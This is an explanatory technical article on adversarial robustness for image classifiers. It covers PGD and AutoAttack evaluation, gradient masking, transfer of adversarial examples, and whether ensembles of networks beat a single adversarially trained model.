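# Ensembles and Populations of Models for Adversarial Robustness, Compared with a Single Robust Model

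## What is a robust classifier, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its predictions correct when someone slightly alters the inputs to cause errors. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image's pixel values and output a score for each class on a fixed list. A change too small for a person to notice can push such a network from the right class to a wrong one, and an input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The usual remedy is to train a single network on altered inputs. Another approach uses several networks, or several versions of one network, in the hope that an attacker who can fool one of them cannot fool the group. Whether this helps is hard to measure, because the reported robustness depends on the strength of the attack used in the test as well as on the defence.

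### The perturbation budget

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct class and $f(x)$ for the vector of class scores. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. An altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $p$ sets the norm that measures it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

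The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. These are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The standard ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, which means the attacker may change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 8 levels out of 255 (about 3% of the range). For example, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

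The usual budgets for the other norms on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Spread evenly over the picture, the ℓ2 budget moves each value by only about 2 levels, and the ℓ1 budget by about 1 level. But an ℓ1 attacker can instead change a dozen values from one end of the range to the other, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. A claim of robustness should therefore specify both the norm and ε.

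### Adversarial training and PGD

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change to an image that gives this network the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change.

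Exact methods for the inner problem do not scale to networks of useful size, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Each update begins with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed, which gives the direction in which changing each value increases the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, because an ℓ∞ budget lets every value move equally far, so a full step in every value increases the loss fastest. It then moves each value by the step size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has left the permitted range $\mathcal{S}$ to the edge of that range. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step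 size of 2, a pixel value of 100 that the random start has shifted to 105 moves to 107 if the gradient is positive. If the gradient is positive again, the step would take the value to 109, and the projection sets it to 108. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images, the attack reached very similar loss values, although it ended in many different places.

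Training on CIFAR-10 used seven such steps of size 2 at ε = 8. The trainer then updates the weights on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary one. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the justification is empirical, based on the consistent fall in the loss on attacked images during training.

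Robust classifiers tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Clean accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Later methods have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still finds it substantial, especially on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset.

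### Why a measured score is an upper bound

That 45.8% came from a 20-step PGD attack. Against the same network at the same budget, a 7-step attack gave 50.0% and a one-step attack gave 56.1%. Accuracy was lower under the stronger attacks because they found more of the network's existing errors.

A model is robust on an image only if it classifies every permitted alteration correctly, but an attack tries only some of them. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, the image counts as robust, even though an untried alteration might still fool the model. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value on the tested images, but never lower. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certified methods instead prove a lower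 bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the accuracy that remains under any attack.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD examples made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, nearly its clean accuracy, against examples made on an ordinarily trained copy. A defence that looks strong only against black-box attacks may therefore add very little robustness. Robustness claims in this literature normally refer to white-box attacks.

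For a defence with random components, white-box access usually means that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their outcomes at test time.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If the score depends on the attack, scores from papers that use different attacks cannot be compared, and a badly tuned attack will make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of ordinary PGD.

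The problem with cross-entropy is easy to miss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, so that PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant produces this state without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model, where merely dividing the scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate reading of its robustness. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is

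$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}} ,$$

where $s_y$ is the score (logit) of the correct class, $m$ the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ the largest and third largest scores overall. Any constant multiplier cancels out.

AutoAttack, the tool that came out of this work, runs four attacks one after another, each on the images that have survived so far:

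- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point found
- the same scheme on a version of the DLR loss that steers towards a particular wrong class, run for nine wrong classes
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients at all

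AutoAttack has no parameters for the user to set. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, though people sometimes claim more for it.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard whose maintainers evaluate submitted models with AutoAttack under fixed budgets. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. Small departures from the protocol change the scores. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and tested on a quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A claimed gain of that size is not evidence of better robustness unless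 both models were evaluated with the same procedure.

Croce and colleagues exclude models from the RobustBench leaderboard if their gradients with respect to the input are zero, if they make random choices when classifying, or if they run an optimisation loop for each input. Standard attacks tend to fail on such models for reasons unrelated to robustness. A random model can also give different answers on repeated runs of the same image, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. The rule against random models excludes defences that pick one of several networks at random for each input.

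### Gradient masking, EoT and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that nevertheless exist nearby. Gradient attacks then fail and the measured score rises, while an attacker who finds a way around the gradients can fool the model as easily as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one major conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. (Adversarial training held up: they measured 47% robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues.)

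Randomness is one source of masking, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless against the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with this by averaging the gradients of many draws before each attack step:

$$g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are independent draws of the defence's random choices, and $f_{r_1}$ is the classifier that results from the first draw. The attack then targets the defence's average behaviour instead of its behaviour on a single draw.

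Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. One is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, which should not happen when the white-box attacker has strictly more information. AutoAttack therefore raises a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning was prompted by a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

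This is why evaluators still need adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they tested. The developers of almost all these defences had already tested them with attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques, mostly writing a simpler loss function whose high values correspond to misclassification and then choosing a suitable method to maximise it. No single recipe worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. The gap between automatic and adaptive evaluation can be very large, particularly for groups of models. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a randomised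 ensemble with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

### From a single ε to a curve

Even a perfect attack at ε = 8/255 measures robust accuracy only at that ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) proposes replacing this single measurement with a curve that gives robust accuracy at every ε. Its attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, and the curve at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. The evaluator allows 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. This number is fixed beforehand, and a greedy procedure chooses which attacks receive the queries. Extra queries can only lower the curve, so a new defence needs no further testing if its curve with fewer queries is already below an established rival's curve with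 the full number.

Rankings of defences can change with the attack budget. Recomputing AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 defences over a range of ℓ2 budgets shifted 17 of them by at least five places. The choice of norm matters even more. One network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 66.5% accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget but only 9.1% at the standard ℓ1 budget.

The method is a less convincing replacement for AutoAttack under ℓ∞, the most studied norm. At AutoAttack's reference budget, the method's 12,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models held out from the tuning, and was 0.2 points weaker on average. The pool also contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious gap for testing ensembles, some of which have owed their scores to gradient masking.

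### Four ways to use several models

Suppose a developer has $M$ trained networks with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. One option is to combine their outputs, usually by averaging the class scores or probabilities, $F(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_{\theta_i}(x)$, which takes $M$ forward passes per prediction. Another is to draw one network at random for each input, which takes a single pass and leaves the attacker unsure which network will be used. A third is to average the weights into one network with parameters $\bar\theta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\theta_i$. This differs from averaging outputs because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the average of two good networks can be useless if their weights are far apart. A fourth is to trace a path through weight space from one trained network to another and select the most robust point along it.

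These choices also determine which of the tools above apply. Weight averaging and path selection both produce one ordinary network, which AutoAttack can test. An output average is also deterministic, and an evaluator can differentiate through all its members at once by attacking the combined output instead of each member separately. If the defense uses a random draw, the evaluator needs at least EoT, and usually an adaptive attack as well.

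## When does an attack on one model also fool another?

Black-box attackers often rely on adversarial examples that transfer from a substitute network, called the surrogate, to the target. This transferability also limits how much an ensemble can improve robustness. Suppose an ensemble averages its members' class scores. If every member ranks the correct class first on an altered image, the average does too, so the attacker must fool at least one member. If the change that fools one member also raises the score of the same wrong class in the others, the ensemble is about as easy to fool as a single network. If the others keep a wide margin for the correct class, the attacker needs a larger change. An ensemble is therefore more robust than its members only where their weaknesses differ. Those weaknesses often coincide, and there are several explanations of why.

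### Shared adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that adversarial examples fill large connected regions around an image. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely the regions of two models are to overlap.

To count the dimensions, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A step of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon$ along $g$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of that increase is enough to cause an error, there are up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually orthogonal directions in which a step of the same length raises the loss enough. For example, if a fifth of the increase is enough, there are up to 25 such directions.

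On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, one fully connected network had an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions per image, and 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The first had an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled the second. These attacks were allowed large changes, though. Their ℓ2 limit of 5 is equivalent to moving each of a digit's 784 pixels by 18% of its range.

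They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where each model's prediction changes. Along an adversarial direction, the average digit reached the source network's boundary after a distance of 1.64, and the other network's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point. An attacker who overshoots a little will usually fool both networks, but one who makes the smallest possible change often will not. Adversarial examples from a method that finds smaller changes transferred only 17% of the time, against 95% for a plain gradient step.

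Adversarial training of the target widened the gap from 0.32 to 0.63, still far too little to stop transfer at a budget of 5. But this was an early form of adversarial training, and stronger training seems to move the boundary far enough to stop most transfer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept nearly all its clean accuracy against examples from an ordinarily trained copy.

### Shared features of the data

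Separately trained models place their boundaries close together partly because they learn from the same data. In a task of telling 3s from 7s, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues shifted each digit towards the average image of the other class, without using any model to choose the shift. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

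Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea into a general account. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

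Useful features that fail the second condition are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a network will learn non-robust features as readily as robust ones, such as the shape of an ear or a tail. An attacker can flip the non-robust features with a change too small for a person to see. Two networks trained for the same task are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a change that flips those features fools both.

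The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a new class at random, made a small change that led an ordinary network to predict that class, and stored the altered image under the new label. Almost all the images looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on them reached good accuracy on the unaltered test set. Because the visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, the network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applies to real photographs.

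This account does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so the division may be less sharp than the definitions suggest. Still, if the account is even partly right, ensemble members trained on the same images will tend to acquire the same weaknesses by default. Making the members differ would mean steering some of them away from patterns that help them classify correctly, which I expect would reduce clean accuracy.

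### Aligned gradients

A more local explanation compares the gradients of the two models. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image. If the attacker takes a small ℓ2 step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_s$, the target's loss changes by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t) .$$

An attack transfers well if the target has a large gradient that points in a similar direction to the surrogate's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies these two factors and a third, the smoothness of the surrogate's loss. On an irregular loss surface, an attack can get stuck at a point that fools only the surrogate. This fits earlier work, cited in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), which found that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures, lower capacity and high test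 accuracy.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) trains ensembles to reduce the cosine similarity between members' loss gradients. This similarity takes little compute to measure, and the paper uses it as a proxy for the overlap between members' adversarial regions.

Dissimilar gradients at an image are weak evidence that two models have different weaknesses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of different models were almost orthogonal, yet the models' decision boundaries aligned very well and untargeted attacks transferred. One likely reason is that a gradient describes the loss only very close to an image, while an attack moves much further away.

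### A worked example with two linear models

Orthogonal gradients can fail to protect an ensemble even when its models are linear. For example, a linear classifier might predict one class if $w\cdot x$ is positive and the other if it is negative. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every coordinate by $r$ against the sign of its weight lowers $w\cdot x$ by $r\|w\|_1$, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_1$.

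Let $w_1=(0.5,\,0.5)$, $w_2=(0.5,\,-0.5)$ and $x=(2m,\,0)$, with $m>0$. Both members give a score of $m$ and both weight vectors have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so changing each coordinate by $m$ is enough to bring either member's score to zero. The attack on the first member is $(-m,\,-m)$, which leaves the second member's score unchanged. The average has weights $(0.5,\,0)$, with an ℓ1 norm of 0.5, so the attacker needs a change of $2m$, twice as large.

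Now let $w_1=(1,\,0)$, $w_2=(0,\,1)$ and $x=(m,\,m)$. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size $m$ again defeats each member, and the gradients are again orthogonal. But the average has a score of $m$ and weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$ with an ℓ1 norm of 1, so a perturbation of size $m$ defeats it too. The attack on the first member changes only the first coordinate, so the attacker can change the second by the same amount without increasing the perturbation's ℓ∞ size, and the resulting change $(-m,-m)$ defeats both members at once.

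In the first example, the members' weights on the second coordinate have opposite signs, while in the second example the members depend on separate coordinates. Under ℓ∞, averaging helps only where weights of opposite sign cancel, and the angle between the gradients does not show whether they do.

Under ℓ2 the angle does decide the matter. For two weight vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, with equal scores on $x$, the average has length $\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of

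$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}} .$$

This is 1 for identical members and √2 (about 1.41) for orthogonal ones, and both examples above gain a factor of √2 under ℓ2. Adding members brings diminishing returns unless they are all nearly orthogonal. If every pair has a cosine of 0.25, even an unlimited number of members at most doubles the distance.

An average of linear models is itself one linear model, so a developer could have trained the classifier with weights $(0.5,\,0)$ directly and had the same robustness. The average of several neural networks is also one network, with parallel branches. It is larger than any member, so a fair test compares it with a single network of the same total size.

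Trained models can behave like the second example. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a marker to two central pixels in each image, with matching signs in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. Only the quadratic model could use this marker. Both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer fooled the other. The attacker could still fool both by adding the two changes together. So even if a test finds that attacks don't transfer between an ensemble's members, a single change may still fool them all.

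### Ensemble adversarial training

A developer can also use several models during training and deploy only one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed this as a repair for adversarial training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Multi-step PGD was too expensive at that scale, so earlier work had used a single-step attack:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\right),$$

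where $y_{LL}$ is the class that the network considers least likely.

This training cut the error rate of Inception v3, a standard image network, under the same attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, with a budget of 16/256. But single-step examples made on a different, undefended network produced a higher error of 36.3%, which is a sign of gradient masking. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.

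The trouble is that the network can lower its training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss surface near the training images so that a single gradient step leads nowhere useful. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues closed off the second way by computing some of the attacks on models that the training could not influence:

1. Take one or more networks that are already trained, and freeze their weights.
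2. For each batch of images, choose the source of the attack at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
3. Replace half of the batch with single-step adversarial examples computed on that source.
4. Update only the network in training.

They tested the result against 20 attacks transferred from three networks not used in training, and from those three combined. The table gives error rates, so lower is better, and the last column shows the worst of the 20 attacks.

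| Network and training | No attack | White-box, single-step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
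| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The frozen models reduced the worst black-box error by about 7 points on both architectures and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Adding a third frozen model reduced that error by only 0.6 points more and made the white-box result much worse, because the network then trained on its own attacks less often. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from training the network on attacks made against other models, and that the diversity of the attacks added little.

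The white-box weakness is more serious than it appears in the table. Against multi-step attacks, or the single-step attack with a random start, the new networks had error rates similar to those of the adversarially trained Inception v3, so the method defends mostly against attackers who do not have the weights.

Even that protection depended on the attacks of the time. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had also derived a bound on the error from future black-box attackers, provided these were not much stronger on average than the attackers in training, but later attackers were much stronger. In a note added in April 2020, they report that the best transfer attack by then cut the model's accuracy to 22% at a budget of 16/255. They add that researchers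 had since scaled multi-step adversarial training, which trains a single network on strong attacks against itself, to ImageNet. This method had superseded their results, which came from training on weak attacks from several models, and was the state of the art for both white-box and black-box robustness.

### Attackers can use several models too

An attacker can also combine several surrogates. The basic method averages their outputs and runs a gradient attack on the average. This favours changes that work on all the surrogates and are therefore more likely to work on an unseen model. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a surrogate ensemble produced more transferable examples than a single surrogate, and they used five-model surrogates to test their defence. However, in the ImageNet tests of Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, attacking all three outside networks together was no stronger than attacking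 them individually.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, give some evidence of what attacks on different models have in common. They computed white-box attacks on ten classifiers, averaged the changes to each image, and compared the average with a filter response that picks out the image's fine detail. With one classifier, the cosine similarity was close to zero. As they added classifiers and ran the attacks for longer, it reached about −0.2, which means that the shared part of the attacks partly works against fine detail. This leaves most of the shared weakness unexplained, but sharpening images before the attack still cut the success rate by 12.7 points for attacks from one surrogate and by 14.7 points for attacks from several.

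Differences in architecture make transfer harder. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used noise to cover the image regions that mattered most to one convolutional network. The accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, fell by less than 10%. This suggests that the members of an ensemble would share fewer weaknesses if it included both families. But attackers can also combine surrogates from both families. Averaging the surrogates' outputs fooled transformer targets 20.3% of the time and convolutional targets 27.6%. When Zou and colleagues also drew on the regions that each surrogate largely ignores, those rates rose to 46.7% and 51.0%. Another 2025 method in their comparison uses several checkpoints of a single model as surrogates,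 so attackers don't need separate training runs.

A defender cannot test against every set of surrogates that an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that complete testing would require finding every region where the target's adversarial examples overlap with those of some other model, which may be infeasible.

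## Does training an ensemble as one system beat training one larger model?

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is itself one larger network. A developer who wants to double the number of weights can therefore train two networks separately and average them, train the two together as one system, or train a single network of twice the size. Researchers at DeepMind compared all three in 2018, and the pair trained together was the most robust. Later work suggests this result is less general, partly because a larger single network probably needs more data and a different training schedule than it got in these comparisons.

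### Joint adversarial training

When a developer trains the members separately, each one learns from adversarial examples made against itself. But the attacker faces the average of all the members, and the changes that fool the average may differ from those that any member met in training. Joint adversarial training removes this mismatch by applying both the attack and the loss to the whole ensemble. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, average the class probabilities of $k$ networks, $\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(x)$, and choose all the weights together:

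$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\bar p(x),y)+\rho\,L(\bar p(\tilde x),y)\right]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example made against $\bar p$, and $\rho$ is the weight on attacked images, which they set to 1. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a little random noise to each.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the averaged output.
3. Compute the loss of the averaged output on the original images and on the attacked ones, and add the two.
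4. Update every member with the gradient of this one loss.

The members differ only because they start from different random weights, whereas some other methods add a loss term that pushes members to differ.

Step 4 changes what each member learns. Write $p_{i,y}$ for the probability that member $i$ gives the correct class. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient that reaches member $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}L=\frac{p_{i,y}}{\sum_j p_{j,y}}\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\left(-\log p_{i,y}\right).$$

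The factor on the right is the full gradient the member would get if it were trained separately on the same image. The fraction is the probability the member gives the correct class, divided by the sum of the probabilities all the members give it. For example, if two members give the correct class 0.6 and 0.2, the first gets three quarters of its full gradient and the second gets a quarter. A member that does badly on an image gets only a weak correction if another member does well on it, so the members can end up specialising in different images.

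### Two networks against one of double size

Grefenstette and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, at the usual budget of ε = 8/255. Their single large network was 1.5 times as wide, so it had roughly as many weights as two of the base networks. They trained each model against a seven-step attack, with three random seeds. The tests included PGD with up to 500 steps and adversarial examples transferred from two ordinarily trained networks.

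| Model | Clean | 20-step PGD | 500-step PGD | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 95% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 95% | 38% | 2% | 22% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 45% | 44% | 81% |
| One network of double size, adversarial training | 85% | 47% | 47% | 84% |
| Two networks, adversarial training separately | not reported | not reported | 47% | not reported |
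| Two networks, adversarial training jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% | 85% |
| Four networks, adversarial training jointly | 88% | 52% | not reported | 86% |

Doubling the number of weights raised robust accuracy by 3 points, whether the developer built a bigger network or averaged two separately trained ones. Training the same two networks jointly raised it by 8 points and also gave better clean accuracy. The order was the same under a different 500-step attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient: 46% for one network, 47% for the double-size one, 49% for the separately trained pair and 55% for the jointly trained pair.

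Averaging alone gave almost no robustness. Two ordinarily trained networks kept 52% accuracy under a 5-step PGD attack and 38% under 20 steps, but only 2% under 500 steps. The 20-step white-box result was already suspect because the transferred attack reduced the pair's accuracy further, to 22%, which is one of the usual signs of gradient masking.

Going from two jointly trained members to four doubled the compute again but left accuracy under 20-step PGD at 52%. The paper did not test whether the extra members would have helped with a better training schedule.

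Two details of the procedure could affect the size of the gain. First, the table reports each model at the training checkpoint that did best under a 5-step attack on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the scores are slightly optimistic. This doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because accuracy under the 20-step attack, averaged over the last ten evaluations, was 43% for the single network, 44% for the double-size network and 52% for the joint pair. Second, the double-size network used the same training settings as the small one, which may not suit it.

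### Weak members in a stronger ensemble

In an appendix, Grefenstette and colleagues took the four-member ensemble apart and attacked each network separately.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The best member was no more robust than a single adversarially trained network, and the worst misclassified half the unaltered images. Joint training therefore produced four incomplete classifiers that work well only together, rather than four good ones that outvote an attacker.

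Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images it classifies robustly, so its correct answers count for more in the average, but they didn't test this. For example, three members might give the correct class 0.3 and a particular wrong class 0.4, while the fourth gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The average is then 0.45 for the correct class and about 0.31 for the wrong one, so the one confident member outweighs the three mistaken ones. Joint training would encourage this pattern, because its gradient corrects each member mostly on the images where that member already contributes.

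A gap this large between members and ensemble also raises the suspicion of gradient masking. Each member converts its class scores into probabilities with a softmax function before the averaging, which can leave a gradient attack with nothing to follow when the member is very confident. To check, Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the raw scores $Z$ and bypassed the softmax, using the loss

$$Z_y-\max_{c\neq y}Z_c ,$$

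which is negative exactly when the member misclassifies the image. They tried three ways of attacking all four members at once: lowering this quantity for a randomly chosen member at each step, for the average of the members, or for the worst case among them. Averaging worked best. They kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, which happened after about 100 steps, and the ensemble still had 49.7% accuracy.

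They also built a second ensemble from the same weights that averages raw scores without a softmax, so the attack matches the classifier exactly. It had 86.4% clean accuracy and 48.7% robust accuracy. They conclude that the original ensemble's true robustness is unlikely to be much lower than 48.7%. This is reasonable evidence against severe masking, but it doesn't bound the original ensemble's robustness, because averaging scores gives different decision boundaries from averaging probabilities.

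The attack without the softmax lowered the four-member ensemble's score by about 2 points compared with 20-step PGD. The paper does not report the same attack on the double-size network, so the ensemble's advantage over that network could be smaller than 5 points. The study also predates AutoAttack. The ranking of the models seems more trustworthy than the exact figures.

### Training the members one after another

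Joint training has to hold every member in memory at once. Boosting instead adds members in sequence and trains each new one on the errors of those before it. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted boosting to defend against adversarial attacks, in a method called MRBoost.

The objective is a margin. Let $Q$ assign a voting weight to every available network, and let $[h_Q(x)]_c$ be the total weight of the networks that vote for class $c$. The margin is the vote for the correct class minus the vote for the most popular wrong class. If four of five equally weighted networks are right and the fifth is wrong, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. MRBoost looks for the weights that make the worst margin as large as possible:

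$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{(x,y)\in S}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left([h_Q(x+\delta)]_y-\max_{y'\neq y}[h_Q(x+\delta)]_{y'}\right)$$

The two minimisations find the image in the training set $S$ and the permitted change to it that bring the ensemble closest to an error. If the result is positive, the ensemble is correct on every training image under every permitted change.

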